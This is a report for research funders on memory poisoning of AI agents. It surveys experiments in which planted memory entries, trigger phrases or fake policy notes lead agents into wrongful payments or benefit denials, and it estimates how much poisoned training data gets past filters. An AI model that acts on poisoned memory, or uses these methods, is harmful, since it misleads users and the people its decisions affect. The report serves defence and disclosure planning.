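| Persistence | How long the agent goes on retrieving the false entry | The assistant still finds the account number after five weeks |
| Later tasks affected | The share of later tasks in which the agent acts on it | Payments prepared to the wrong account |
| Other agents affected | How many agents read the entry or copy it | The accounts department's agent picks up the same number |
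| Time to detection | Days from the hostile message to the first alarm | Five weeks or more, if the supplier's complaint is the first sign |
| Clean restoration | Whether a repair removes the false entry and keeps the good ones | The number is gone and every other supplier's details remain |

Memory systems can rank differently on different measures. In MemoryDojo, agents using Letta retrieved the tuned poison less often than agents using A-MEM (in 72% of later tasks, compared with 93%) but acted on it slightly more often (46%, compared with 44%).

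The amount already in memory also changes the results. In longer runs that mixed several kinds of work, Letta's agents acted on the poisoned entries in about 15% of later tasks. When Yang and colleagues first loaded the memory with around 50 harmless conversations, the figure fell to zero. Another system, Memora, was still affected at least once in 45% of runs. Products in use have many entries in memory, so a grant agreement should require tests on a memory store that holds months of ordinary entries.

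### Experiments on poisoned memories

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) planted false examples in the memories of three agents, one that drove a simulated car, one that answered questions and one that managed health records. They searched for a short trigger phrase that, when included in a user's request, would make the memory return the planted examples. The driving agent's memory held about 23,000 past experiences, and the attack added 20. The abstract reports an average success rate above 80%, but in the results the attack retrieved the planted examples 81.2% of the time and achieved the attacker's final aim, such as a collision, 62.6% of the time.

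The attack lowered accuracy on ordinary requests by less than one percentage point on average, so routine quality checks would probably have missed it. But the models are old, and an outsider who can only send an email would struggle to get the trigger phrase into the buyer's own request.

Later attacks need no trigger. In *The Containment Gap*, Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026) first examined three popular frameworks for building agents, LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK, for six safeguards, including checks on memory entries, limits on tools and monitoring. Across the 18 combinations of framework and safeguard, no safeguard was active by default. In ten cases it had to be set up, and in eight it was missing. All three frameworks lacked checks on memory entries, although the OpenAI framework had no memory of its own.

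They then built a simulated agent on LangChain to decide welfare claims. The agent was meant to approve applicants with an income below $40,000 and a household of more than two people. In each of three runs it processed 40 claims, and at the eleventh claim the researchers added a fake policy note to its memory, with an instruction to deny applicants from Region B who earned less than $30,000. The agent then wrongly denied every eligible applicant covered by the note. The wrongful denial rate for Region B reached 88.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 90.8% to 55.8%.

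The 88.9% comes from a very small model and few applicants, so it is a poor guide to what would happen in a real benefits office. Two larger models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, also reversed every targeted decision, though their overall accuracy fell only to 87.5%.

A more complicated eligibility rule made the attack harder to notice. With GPT-4o-mini, overall accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90%, while the rate of wrongful denials in Region B rose from 25% to 87.5%. An agency that monitored only overall accuracy would have had little reason to investigate. The manufacturer would have the same problem if it tracked the share of payments that went through but not the number of changes to each supplier's account.

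*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tracked poisoned entries through to harm and repair. The researchers ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. In one case, which resembles the purchasing example, a document for a new supplier gives payment instructions that are valid until 30 June. The agent stores them without the date and in July pays an obsolete account. The table gives the share of all cases that reached each stage.

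| Stage | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The agent writes to memory | 91.1% |
| The hostile content is in the stored entry | 84.2% |
| The agent retrieves it in a later task | 76.1% |
| The agent acts on it | 53.7% |
| The attack has its intended effect outside the agent | 50.3% |

The largest drop came when the agent decided whether to follow what it had retrieved, while the memory software filtered out much less. The percentages are approximate because the team ran each case once per combination and relied mostly on an AI judge that agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

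Two other comparisons found the problem widespread. According to *AgentCanary* (2026), poisoned memory worked against most of the models tested. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) reports that agents repeated a planted false claim in 66.9% to 92.8% of responses, depending on the framework. The framework with the lowest rate, OpenClaw, also gave the fewest correct answers when there was no attack. An agent that uses its memory poorly can look secure, so a project should report ordinary performance next to every security result.

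### What faster detection is worth

Suppose the manufacturer's staff run 200 sessions a day with the assistant, and a tenth of them read the poisoned entry. The number of affected sessions is

sessions per day × share that read the entry × days until detection

This is 200 × 0.1 × 14 = 280 sessions if detection takes 14 days, and 40 if it takes two. Halving the chance that a false entry gets into the memory would halve the expected number of affected sessions, whereas cutting detection time from 14 days to two would reduce it by six-sevenths.

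Reading the entry does not always lead to harm. With the tuned attack on Mem0, agents acted on the poison in 29% of the later tasks in which they retrieved it. At that rate, about 82 of the 280 sessions would be harmful, and about 12 of the 40. But the entry can also spread. If copies raised the share of sessions that read it from a tenth to a fifth in the second week, the 14-day total would be 420. The count keeps rising until somebody removes the entry, so three more days of repair work would add 60 sessions in either case, unless the manufacturer switched off the assistant's memory in the meantime.

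Engineers can be slow to detect false data in an agent's memory because they look for the fault elsewhere. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Misattribution Gap* that when an agent misbehaves, engineers assume the model is at fault and retest or retrain it, and that an attacker can exploit this habit. In the purchasing example, a new version of firm B's model would still read the same false number from firm C's store.

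Benchmarks cannot measure well how long staff take to notice a false memory entry, because they run tasks one after another with no staff watching. A funded project could plant harmless false entries, such as a wrong preference for delivery notes, in the memory of a working product. The manufacturer and its suppliers would give permission, but the people who monitor the assistant would not know when the entries were planted. If staff found 12 of 20 entries within 60 days, the project should report the eight they missed as well as the average detection time for the 12, because the average alone would make the monitoring look faster than it was.

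### Recording where each memory came from

An origin label would link the false account number to the email it came from. Firm D's connector would label the message as coming from outside, firm A's software would keep the label when it turned the message into a memory, and firm C would store the label with the memory and return them together.

Labels on memory entries have no effect unless a rule uses them. One common rule ranks outside entries lower when the software searches the memory. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this rule on Aegis, a memory product made by Karunanidhi's own company, and reported unfavorable results. The attack consisted of plain false statements, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's account. These made up only 1.2% of the memory but cut the accuracy of the agent's answers from 85% to 30%.

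At the weight the company had shipped, the ranking rule made no detectable difference, because the false statements closely matched the wording of the questions and this raised their ranking more than the rule lowered it. A heavier weight helped when most outside content was harmless, raising accuracy from about 32% to 70%. But when the correct answers also came from outside, the rule excluded them along with the false ones, and accuracy fell to about 4%. The purchasing assistant resembles this case, because most of its information about suppliers arrives by email. Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited number of places for outside entries in each set of results, but has not built such a system.

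Attackers can also get rid of the label. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that an attacker can change the signals that defences rely on, whether these are an entry's content or the record of what it was derived from. For example, the assistant might summarise the supplier's email, and the software might then label the summary as the assistant's own work. Louck's remedy is to fix an entry's authority according to its origin when the software first writes it. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes a related rule:

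trust in an entry = the lower of (trust in its source, trust in its content)

Under this rule, an email cannot be trusted more than its source, however confident its tone, and the same limit applies to any summary that uses its information. The likely drawback is that low trust spreads. If the assistant combines one email with ten internal records, the result is only as trusted as the email, and after a year few entries may be trusted enough to use.

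Origin checks have worked well against some attacks between agents. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), poisoning spread to other agents at a rate of about 3% with the checks and 62% to 64% without them. But the checks in that system also marked down entries that sounded like instructions, and the false account number doesn't sound like an instruction.

### Keeping unconfirmed entries apart

Another approach is to hold outside information in a separate store until something confirms it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a design in which the agent can only propose a new memory. Software outside the model's control decides whether to move it to the trusted store, which accepts only short, structured entries. In the purchasing example, the new account number would stay a proposal until a buyer called the supplier to confirm it, and the assistant would keep using the old one in the meantime.

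The structured store can hold an account number or a delivery day, but not a page of notes on how a supplier negotiates, and the paper presents this loss as necessary for safety. Confirmation also takes staff time. If the assistant proposed 30 changes a day and each took four minutes to check, the manufacturer's staff would spend two hours a day on checks. Under pressure, they might start to approve proposals without ringing anyone, and the separation would then give no protection. Requiring confirmation only for facts that can affect payments or shipments would be more practical.

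### Checking entries before the software stores them

Hossain and colleagues wrote a small program that compares each new entry with a list of suspicious patterns and rejects any match. It prevented every wrongful denial caused by the fake note in the simple test and took about 0.016 milliseconds per check. In the more complicated test with GPT-4o-mini, a sixth of the targeted decisions still changed.

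These results give little evidence about other attacks. The patterns covered attempts to override policy or deny particular groups, as the fake note did, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that rewording could defeat them. The program also rejects any outside text that is not in JSON, a format for structured data. In the purchasing example, it would refuse every supplier email written in ordinary prose, even accurate ones, but accept a false account number sent as JSON. Hossain and colleagues offer a proof that checking entries and restricting actions together prevent lasting harm from a single poisoned entry, but they assume that the check rejects every hostile entry.

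More elaborate filters also miss plain false statements. The one in Aegis caught 83% of the prompt injections in Karunanidhi's tests but none of the 360 false statements. Nothing in the wording of "You have 15 playlists" shows that the right number is 20, so a better text filter would not solve the problem. Catching the error requires an outside source, such as the playlist itself or the supplier's telephone number.

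A check in which a model rates the trustworthiness of each memory entry can be too strict or too lenient. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) reports that in one experiment the check rejected every entry, including the harmless ones, and left the agent with an empty memory. In another, it accepted 54 poisoned entries and gave each a perfect score.

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured what defences cost when nobody is attacking. The study ran four of them on five long conversations, with three runs for each condition:

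| Defence | Extra tokens | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Search for suspicious phrases | 0% | Nothing |
| Origin check | 0% | Nothing |
| Model that screens each message before storage | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| Model that screens each memory on retrieval | 3.0% | 2.2% of retrieved memories |
| All four together | 4.5% | Roughly the same as the two models |

None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points. Still, the model that screened retrieved memories withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 decisions to withhold found good reason in the content for only two.

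The origin check blocks anything that does not come from the user. It seems to have no drawbacks only because every message in the test conversations counted as the user's, so there was nothing to block. On the purchasing assistant, it would block all the suppliers' emails. A funder should therefore pay for tests of how much a defense interferes with the kind of work the product does.

Bhowmik also corrected an earlier version of the study, which had attributed a 4.4-percentage-point loss in accuracy to the retrieval screen. That version used a different model for the runs with the screen, and the change of model accounted for 2.9 of the points. Grant holders can avoid this mistake by changing only the defence between runs.

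### Limiting what a poisoned memory can do

Permissions can prevent the loss even if the false entry stays in the memory. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes checking, immediately before the agent acts, whether an entry has the authority to support the action. The check relies on the platform's own record of the entry's source and ignores the entry's wording. For the purchasing assistant, the rule could block payments to any account number that appears only in unconfirmed entries.

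Simple permission checks add little delay. Hossain and colleagues tried 100 unauthorised actions, such as reading files outside an agent's folder, and all of them succeeded. After the researchers added a list of permitted tools and locations, none succeeded, and the check added about 0.13 milliseconds per action. But a list of permitted tools would not stop the payment to the attacker, because paying invoices is the assistant's job. The system must also check where the account number came from, which will delay some legitimate payments when a supplier changes banks.

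Permissions protect least against false beliefs that lead an agent to make choices it is allowed to make. For example, an attacker could plant the claim that one supplier is unusually reliable. This kind of poisoning is harder to study, and a vendor is less likely to study it unprompted, because no single order the agent places looks wrong.

### Expiry, rollback and repair

Other defences deal with false entries that get through. One is expiry, in which the software deletes an entry after a set period unless someone renews it. A 30-day limit would have removed the false account number before the invoice arrived five weeks later, but it would also have removed the correct details of any supplier that invoices once a quarter. And if the assistant had paid the attacker within the 30 days, the payment record would have contained the same number with a new date.

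Expiry of stored memories needs more testing. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes dedicated defences against memory poisoning as an emerging area with limited work. A project could compare several time limits on the same memory store and report how many poisoned entries and how many useful ones each limit removed.

Rollback restores the whole memory from a copy made before the attack. It is reliable if the copy is clean, but it erases everything the assistant has learned since the copy was made. At 200 sessions a day, going back 14 days discards what 2,800 sessions added, while going back two days discards what 400 added. Faster detection therefore reduces both the amount of memory lost in recovery and the number of affected sessions. Neither method recovers money that has already left the manufacturer's account.

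Selective repair means removing hostile entries from an agent's memory while keeping the good ones. MemSecBench tested this by giving agents a neutral request to clean up their memory, without telling them which entry was false. Agents removed or neutralised the hostile content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but in only 56.1% did they also keep all the good entries the test required. A funder that paid only for removing hostile content would reward an agent that wiped its entire memory.

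How well repair worked depended on the agent software and model as well as the memory system. With A-MEM as the memory system, repair succeeded in 93% of poisoned cases for one combination of agent software and model and in 21% for another. Firm C therefore cannot promise its customers a clean recovery without knowing which agent software and model they use.

Copies of poisoned entries make repair harder. In MemoryDojo's tests with tuned attacks, 37% to 63% of the later tasks that retrieved any poisoned entry retrieved a new or rewritten one, sometimes along with the original. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a method for tracing harmful behaviour back to the entries that caused it, but an investigator must already have seen the harm and be able to replay the events. The method becomes less effective as the number of poisoned entries rises, and it would not work at all if firm A kept no logs.

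### Shared designs, component lists and identities

Origin labels and repairs both depend on several companies' products working together. After a workshop held by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks, Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) set out what this would require in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*. They write that competition gives companies little incentive to put security first and will probably produce incompatible products. Their recommendations have not been formally peer reviewed, and Palo Alto Networks may sell products that address some of them, but several fit the purchasing example well.

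Nichols and colleagues propose a shared architecture, which is an agreed map of an agent's parts and their connections. Computer networks have had one for decades in the OSI model, which divides communication into seven layers so engineers can say where an attack takes place. With a similar map for agents, the manufacturer could specify in its contract that the origin label must survive the step from connector to memory, and all the suppliers would know which step that was. Nichols and colleagues accept that an agent's parts do not form neat layers, and that companies may need incentives or regulation before they adopt a common map.

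A component list, or software bill of materials, would record which versions of firm B's model, firm C's store and firm D's connector the assistant uses. If a researcher found a flaw in one version of the store, the manufacturer could check within minutes whether the assistant was affected. However, an agent's behaviour changes as its memory grows, so two assistants with identical lists may respond differently to the same email. Nichols and colleagues suggest adding the results of standard behaviour tests to the version record.

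Agents also need identities that others can verify. *AgentKernel* (2026) notes that most frameworks rely on self-declared names or access keys, neither of which proves who built an agent or what it may do. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that this part of agent security has received too little attention. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes traceable identity among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. An identity would let firm C record which agent wrote an entry and find everything else that agent had written, but it would not show that the entry was true.

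Nichols and colleagues describe recovery as a sequence of detection, isolation, diagnosis, repair and verification. During isolation, the agent would enter a safe state, without its tools and with little or no ability to write to memory, while security logging continued. They also suggest disposable agents, which start each task as a clean copy of an approved template. A disposable assistant could not carry the false account number from March to April unless it read the number from a shared store, but the buyer would have to supply the background for every task.

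Nichols and colleagues class component lists, versioning and identity as engineering needs. A university grant that rewards new publications is a poor way to pay for this work. A contract for working software, with money for maintenance, would be better. The National Science Foundation's PESOSE call on agent protocols already covers part of the work on identity.

### What companies will do for themselves

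| Work | Likely without public money? | Useful public contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limits and approval rules in one product | Yes, because customers ask for them | Little |
| Filters for new memories | Yes, as a product feature | Independent tests with plain false statements and ordinary work |
| Backups and rollback of one store | Mostly | A standard recovery test |
| Origin labels that pass between suppliers | Unlikely, since firms A, C and D must all take part | An open format, working software and attacks on the labels |
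| Component lists and agent identities | Partly, in incompatible forms | A common format and maintenance |
| Removing copies held by other companies' agents | Unlikely | A tested method for warning them and confirming removal |

The division between the two groups can change. AgentKernel argues that without a record of where each entry came from, companies cannot safely share a memory between agents or departments, and staff go back to keeping separate stores and reconciling them by hand. Customers who want shared memories may therefore pay for labels that record each entry's origin. A large vendor that supplies the connector, the agent software and the store could build these labels into all three without a grant. The case for public funding is stronger when a manufacturer buys these parts from different firms, but weaker if those firms have already agreed on a label format.

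For the standard recovery test, a public contract could specify a memory store with 1,000 good entries and 20 false ones, some already copied. Suppliers would have one working day to repair it without a list of the false entries. An independent team would then count the good entries that remained and run 300 tasks that the false entries would have affected before the repair. The test would also show whether the suppliers could work together, because firm C can delete an entry but may need firm A's logs to find it.

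An open label format has a different problem. Firm C gains nothing from storing the label until firm D's connector supplies it, and firm D has no reason to supply a label that nobody stores. A grant could pay three or more suppliers to add the format within the same six months, and withhold part of the money until a label had stayed attached all the way from email to payment, including through a summary written by the assistant.

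## Publishing and sharing the findings

Suppose a team funded by a grant to attack origin labels finds that the label disappears when the purchasing assistant summarises a supplier's emails. Firms A and C need every detail to repair their products. The manufacturer needs to know that it should ring suppliers about new bank details, but it doesn't need the text of the attack. Other researchers want the method, but a thief would also want all of this information.

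If a grant only requires the team to "publish the results," the team must settle these conflicts alone. The funder can instead decide in advance who should receive each product of the research.

| Product | Benefit of open publication | Main danger | Suggested release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Others can repeat and criticise the study | Small, unless the description points to an unfixed product | Open, at once |
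| Test code | Every vendor can run the same test | Vendors train on the tasks; thieves get a ready-made tool | Open for the software, restricted for the held-back tasks |
| Aggregate results | Buyers can compare products | Thieves learn which product is weakest | Open, with product names after a delay |
| Working attacks | Defenders can try them on their own products | Thieves can copy them | Suppliers and vetted testers first, the public later |
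| Unpatched weaknesses | Users can switch off the affected feature | Users who miss the news are exposed | Restricted to those who can act, with a deadline |
| Incident reports | Others can recognise the same attack | The report exposes the victim and its customers | Full report restricted, anonymised summary open |

Gekker and colleagues, whose workshop ranked information sharing second in importance, point out that a weakness found today may be irrelevant within months, because models and the ways companies use them change so fast. A one-year embargo could outlast the product version it was meant to protect. Restricted sharing favours companies the researchers have heard of. A start-up that sells memory stores might learn of a weakness from a paper published in June, three months after its larger competitors were told.

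### Why coordinated disclosure fits agents badly

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the affected supplier about a weakness and allows time for a fix, often 90 days, before publishing. This works well when the researcher can reliably reproduce the flaw, one supplier maintains the faulty code, and a patch removes the problem. Weaknesses in agents often meet none of these conditions.

Hayum and colleagues note that an agent's weaknesses are harder to reproduce because the same input can produce different outputs. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, a supplier that tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it work. The supplier would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The result also depends on what is already in the agent's memory. A useful report therefore includes a copy of the agent's memory from the test, the versions of the model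 and software, and the number of successful and failed attempts.

Nobody can patch a model line by line, and Hayum and colleagues add that a repair is hard to confirm even after retraining. By the 3 ÷ *n* approximation, a supplier needs about 600 attempts with no successes to show that a 5% attack success rate has fallen below 0.5%. The researcher and the supplier should agree early on which test to use and what rate would count as a repair.

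The problem may also involve several suppliers. Firm A can argue that firm C's store should have kept the label, and firm C can reply that the summary arrived without one. Other companies may use the store in hundreds of products, and each company the researcher warns makes a leak more likely.

A supplier may not accept that a reported weakness is a security problem. In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a hostile document could plant lasting false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report and classed the problem as a model safety issue. Rehberger then showed that a planted memory could make the Mac version of ChatGPT send everything the user typed to an attacker. That September OpenAI blocked this data leak, which resembled an ordinary software flaw, but outsiders could still plant memories.

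### One finding from discovery to publication

A hypothetical timetable for the lost label shows the decisions a research team would face in 2027.

| Date | What happens | Who receives what | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The false account number passes the payment check in 12 of 40 attempts | Nobody outside the team | Save the logs and a copy of the test memory |
| 9 March | The team reports the weakness | Firms A and C get everything except the test memory; the funder gets a title and a date | Publish on 7 June, after 90 days |
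| 23 March | Firm C reproduces the attack, but firm A fails in ten attempts | Both firms get the test memory | Keep the date |
| 6 April | The team finds that two other vendors' stores lose the label | Both vendors and a coordination centre get the report | Use one publication date for all |
| 4 May | Firms A and C release changes, after which 2 of 300 attempts succeed | Customers learn what to do, but not how the attack works | Ask customers to confirm new bank details by telephone |
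| 7 June | One of the other vendors has still not replied | The public gets the method, success rates and affected versions | Name the silent vendor's product, but hold back the attack texts |
| 6 September | The team repeats the test on current versions | The public gets the attack texts and code | Release them unless the success rate has risen |

Firm A's ten failures on 23 March do not show that the report was wrong. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, so a difference in set-up is more likely than bad luck, and Firm A had tested with an empty memory. The team could have saved two weeks by sending the copy on 9 March.

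The hardest decision is whether to publish on 7 June, when the attack still works occasionally. If the team waited for a perfect repair, it might never publish. Naming the silent vendor's product shows thieves where to look, but it is the only way the team can reach that vendor's customers, who can protect themselves by turning off summaries. If thieves began using the attack in April, the timetable would have to change, and the team should give customers the protective advice at once, even if no supplier had a repair ready.

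### The available channels

No single channel in late 2026 would get this finding to everyone who needs it. The CVE list gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that suppliers and customers can be sure they mean the same one. MITRE runs the list with money from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and in April 2025 the contract came within a day of lapsing. The flaw in firm C's store could get a number because it affects particular versions. Some hijacking attacks could too. EchoLeak, in which one email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak company data, received a number in 2025. But Microsoft controlled that whole product, whereas a general tendency of firm B's model to follow hostile text has no such clear boundary.

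MITRE's ATLAS catalogue describes types of attack rather than flaws in particular products, so it suits a finding that applies to several memory stores. It has had an entry on poisoned agent memory since 2025. In *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a filing for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Siskind, Shea and Chernin (2026) call for DARPA and the National Science Foundation to fund much wider coverage of agents, including attacks that move from one agent to another.

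To reach several suppliers at once, the team could use VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University through which CISA coordinates disclosure. The newer Gold Eagle clearinghouse deals with weaknesses found by AI, whereas the lost label is a weakness in an AI product. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reports that AI companies, banks and utilities will use Gold Eagle to avoid duplicating work on software flaws that advanced models discover. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, CISA tells people to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure.

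Companies in sectors such as finance and energy warn one another through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. Siskind and colleagues want these centres to require reports of agent incidents that trace the chain of consequences. For the false bank account, that chain would run from the email to the memory entry to the payment. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a separate centre for AI. Siskind and colleagues urged CISA to launch it immediately, but it remains a proposal.

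CISA's role is uncertain. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency is not part of the task force and that experts think its absence could hamper its work with operators of critical infrastructure. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes only a discussion of possible approaches. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers an August report that argued for making CISA the lead agency for AI.

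Europe relies less on voluntary reporting. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report any weakness that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. That would cover a weakness being used to steal something, but not one that only researchers have exploited.

### The case for sharing across borders

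*Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that no single country can build the evidence, testing capacity and working practices needed for AI security. The article gives its authors' views, not the OECD's. The argument is that an attacker who can adapt one prompt injection to several models needs less effort for each attack, and vendors in different countries may all be exposed to the same injection. Agents have also begun to handle real money across borders. In March 2026, Banco Santander and Mastercard announced what they called Europe's first live payment by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework.

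The article sets three research priorities: transferable prompt injections, the security of agents and their tools, and the poisoning of models through training data. It then asks the G7 and the OECD's partnership on AI to build four things:

- shared benchmarks and test environments
- better channels for information about weaknesses, because these often fit existing disclosure procedures poorly
- common reference points for secure design
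- regular exchanges between governments, researchers and companies

The case is convincing for benchmarks and methods, which a country can share and still use. It is weaker for unfixed vulnerabilities. A government that learns how to hijack a widely used agent might prefer to use the vulnerability for spying, and its partners know this. The article says that channels should allow both transparency and the secure handling of sensitive information, but it does not explain how to resolve the conflict between them. It also does not propose a budget.

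It gives government AI institutes a more manageable task. Several, including CAISI and UK AISI, belong to an international network on AI measurement and evaluation that could align test methods. The team with the lost label could take its method to that network and report the unfixed weakness to the suppliers.

### Proposals in the AI integrity report

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) address secret changes to a model during its development, such as a hidden trigger that makes it write insecure code. Such changes are closer to the machine-learning meaning of "model hijacking" than to a hostile email, but their proposals for sharing would also affect research on agents.

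Under one proposal, the US government would organise two kinds of attack exercise. Intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' systems, and private security firms would try to poison models on separate test equipment. One or two companies would volunteer for the first year, and by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts. The government would classify the results and share anonymised lessons with the participating companies.

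Their own arithmetic shows why some results are sensitive. A 2025 experiment by Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute planted a hidden trigger in models of different sizes with only 250 malicious documents, or about 287,000 tokens. If a developer filters its training data, the attacker has to plant

tokens needed = 287,000 ÷ share of poisoned text that the filter misses

An attacker would need to plant about 29 million tokens to get past a filter that catches 99% of the poison, and 287 million to get past one that catches 99.9%. Even the larger figure is only 0.00029% of the training data for the very large model that Banerjee and Aarne consider. An attacker could use a published miss rate to work out how much to plant, but customers would also need that figure to compare developers.

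Banerjee and Aarne also propose an AI information-sharing centre with a broader purpose than the one in the AI Action Plan. They criticise the plan's centre for covering companies that use AI in critical infrastructure but not those that develop AI. Under their proposal, the government would warn developers about active attackers and newly found weaknesses, and developers would send the government incident reports and details of new attacks. Their remaining proposals are voluntary NIST security standards at three levels and research programmes under three new managers at agencies such as DARPA.

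Their member list has five leading AI developers, four cloud providers and four parts of the US government. In the purchasing example, that might include firm B but not firms A, C and D, so the companies best placed to repair the lost label would hear nothing. Anonymity is also weak in such a small group. If only one of the five developers offers a certain memory feature, an anonymised report about it identifies that developer. A public programme could require the centre to admit suppliers of memory stores and connectors, or at least to pass warnings on to them.

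### Why companies hold back

A company that tells others about an incident may give evidence to a future plaintiff, and may lose customers if the report becomes public. Sharing technical details with competitors can raise antitrust questions. The details may also include trade secrets or a customer's data, which a contract may forbid the company to disclose. Gekker and colleagues list antitrust, liability and contracts among the barriers to sharing, and recommend precise rules on which information is in scope.

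Sometimes the company has nothing left to share. Hayum and colleagues report that AI providers attract business customers by promising not to keep their inputs or outputs. They suggest that providers keep technical records of agents' behaviour, but not the content of the work, for a minimum period such as 30 days. That would help with a hijacked order, where the damage happens within minutes. But the false account number arrived five weeks before the payment, so the provider could have deleted the record of its arrival five days before the money was sent.

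The United States has tried to remove the legal obstacles with its Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share signs of an attack or defensive measures. Mondaq lists antitrust protection, confidentiality and protection from regulatory enforcement among its other benefits. The hostile email would probably count as a sign of an attack, since the definition includes methods of defeating a security control, but the law may not cover a record of what the assistant did afterwards. Hayum and colleagues say that the law does not account for data on the behaviour of AI systems, and Banerjee and Aarne say that existing antitrust protections may not cover information about attacks such as data poisoning.

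Legal protection has not been enough to keep organisations sharing information. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major federal contributor stopped sending them. Legal protection removed one deterrent to sharing without adding an incentive. Sector centres have tried anonymity, and the finance centre lets members submit reports without their names. Gekker and colleagues describe such centres as effective, but they credit a combination of governance, reporting systems and links with government, so it is hard to say how much anonymity helped.

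The law has also become unreliable. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) describes two lapses, and the latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would renew the law until 2035 and add a definition of AI. In July, the Senate failed to begin debate on its own version of the bill. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists on adding a provision on speech. A research programme that starts in 2027 should write confidentiality and permission to share into its contracts with suppliers, though a contract cannot protect the suppliers from claims by outsiders.

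### Does publishing attacks help defenders?

Supporters of publication argue that suppliers fix weaknesses faster under public pressure. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this for ordinary software in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They found that disclosure made a supplier nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

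Opponents argue that publication arms attackers, and evidence supports them too. Bilge and Dumitraş (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, studied 18 software flaws that attackers had used before the public knew of them. After disclosure, attacks spread from a few targets to many, and their volume rose by as much as 100,000 times. But the attacks had begun an average of 312 days before disclosure, so secrecy had not protected the early victims.

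Neither result transfers easily to agents, because both come from software that suppliers can patch. If firm B has no reliable repair to offer, public pressure achieves less and attackers can use the attack for longer. But a company that runs its agent as an online service can change it for every customer overnight, whereas users of ordinary software may take months to install a patch.

Secrecy also hurts small vendors. Kurakin and colleagues found that most researchers keep their adaptive attackers private. A small vendor may therefore have only a weak public tool to test with, while a capable criminal can build a stronger one.

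Anthropic and its partners faced the same choice over their 250 poisoned documents. They published because they thought poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the training data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to the poisoned text. They also thought developers would not defend against an attack that seemed impractical to them. The first reason applies less well to poisoning an agent's memory, because an attacker who fails can send another email the next day.

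The more work a published attack would save a thief, the more useful it is to withhold it. The attacks on memory in MemoryDojo used text tuned to each system, which takes skill and computing power to produce, so delaying its release gives suppliers time to respond. But anyone who understands the weakness can write an ordinary business email with a false account number, so withholding the wording of that email would protect nobody. A team should therefore delay releasing tuned texts and automated attackers, but publish plain examples together with advice on how to stop them.

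### Terms for the grant

The funder can turn these decisions into conditions before the work starts. For the project on origin labels, they might read:

- The team releases its methods, software and aggregate results under an open licence that permits commercial use. It gives working attacks to suppliers and vetted testers under a separate agreement until the embargo ends.
- The embargo lasts 90 days from the first report to a supplier. The team may extend it once, by 30 days, if a supplier gives a date for its repair. It ends early if attackers start to use the weakness.
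- The team names a person at each supplier who will receive reports. If that person does not reply within seven days, the report goes to a coordination centre.
- The team or a named successor maintains the test software for two years after the grant ends.

A research-only licence would defeat the purpose, because firm C could not build the test into its own development work. Suppliers may correct errors in a draft during the embargo but should not be able to block publication, because the supplier with the worst result would have the strongest reason to do so.

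The conditions should also specify what the funder receives. Some public programmes partner with intelligence agencies, as Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research does with GCHQ. A supplier may refuse to cooperate if it suspects that an agency will keep a weakness in its product secret and exploit it. The timetable above therefore gives the funder only a title and a date until publication. An American funder should also check the general rules on grants before setting terms for several years. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) reports that the current stopgap budget prevents the White House budget office from completing its proposed changes to those rules, but only until 11 December.

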